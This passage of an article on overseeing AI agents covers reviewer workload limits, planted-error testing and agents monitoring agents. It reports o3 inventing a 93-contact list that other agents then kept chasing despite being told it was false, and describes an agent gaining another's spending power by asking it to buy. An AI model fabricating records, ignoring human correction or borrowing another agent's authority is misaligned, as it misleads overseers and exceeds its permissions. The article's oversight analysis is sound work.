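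More worryingly, Pogorelec reports that 87% of managers wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, and 45% believed their staff used its output without checking it. Among companies that had introduced or expanded AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. These figures reflect opinions rather than measured failures, but a company that has lost track of an agent's permissions can't enforce a table like the laboratory's.

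Only 38% of organisations have a formal AI governance programme, according to BSI's *Human by Design* (2026). BSI sells certification, including to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification means an auditor found that the organisation's management system met the standard, but it doesn't show that a particular agent is safe or that its reviewers catch errors.

IMDA also doesn't report any test of whether organisations that follow its framework catch more errors or have fewer incidents. Its case studies describe what companies set up, and most of the results in them are savings of money or time. Dayos cut its annual licence costs by $121,000, and the compliance software company Cyber Sierra cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. None of the companies reports how often its human reviewers miss errors. IMDA's advice to restrict access has a clear rationale,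 since an agent can't use a tool it doesn't have, but its advice on human approval needs evidence from real reviewers.

### When several agents outrun their reviewers

A purchasing officer who can handle one agent's requests may not keep up with requests from ten. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this oversight saturation in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. The framework focuses on failures that arise when agents interact. In mid-2026, the industry representatives consulted for it rarely built systems in which agents deliberately coordinated, but agents that work separately can also overload a reviewer.

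Suppose the officer has four hours a day for approvals and needs five minutes for each, which is enough time for 48 requests. If the laboratory adds agents for travel, repairs and advertising and the total rises to 120 requests a day, the officer has two minutes for each. Approval fatigue may then reduce the quality of the checks further.

Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system would slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Automatic rules would handle low-risk, reversible actions, and reviewers would have tools for searching the logs and be able to stop an agent or undo its work. Keeping some decisions entirely for people could help preserve their skills.

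A workload limit costs money whenever it pauses an agent, so managers have a reason to set it too high. Planting errors for reviewers to find can provide a better basis for the limit. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what reviewers catch under normal pressure with what they catch when they have enough time. If the purchasing officer finds 18 of 20 planted errors at 48 requests a day but only 11 at 120, the laboratory knows that working faster reduces accuracy.

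Both frameworks also suggest using agents to monitor other agents. This adds monitoring capacity, but agents built on similar models can miss the same problems. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time.

Detecting a problem may also achieve little if nobody corrects it. In 31% of the 95 failed runs examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, something flagged a deviation, but no response removed the error.

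In mid-2025, an error spread among agents in the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Using models from different companies didn't prevent the mistake. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, which would have made the empty file easier to recognise.

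Agents can also get around permissions by asking each other for help. For example, the travel agent might have no authority to buy equipment but ask the purchasing agent to order a laptop. If the purchasing agent assumes the request is legitimate, the travel agent has in effect gained the purchasing agent's spending power. The remedy is to check at the moment of purchase whether a person with enough authority wanted the laptop, and to give each agent in a chain no more authority than its part of the task requires. Shutting down an agent should also stop any others it has started.

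These controls are easiest to apply when one organisation runs every agent. If a supplier also uses an agent, the laboratory can't inspect that agent's logs or switch it off. Companies can agree on shared rules and records, for example through a marketplace. When there is no such agreement, Reid and colleagues recommend distrusting the other agent by default and verifying each interaction. The laboratory can still set its own ordering system to reject any order above the limit, whatever the two agents have negotiated.
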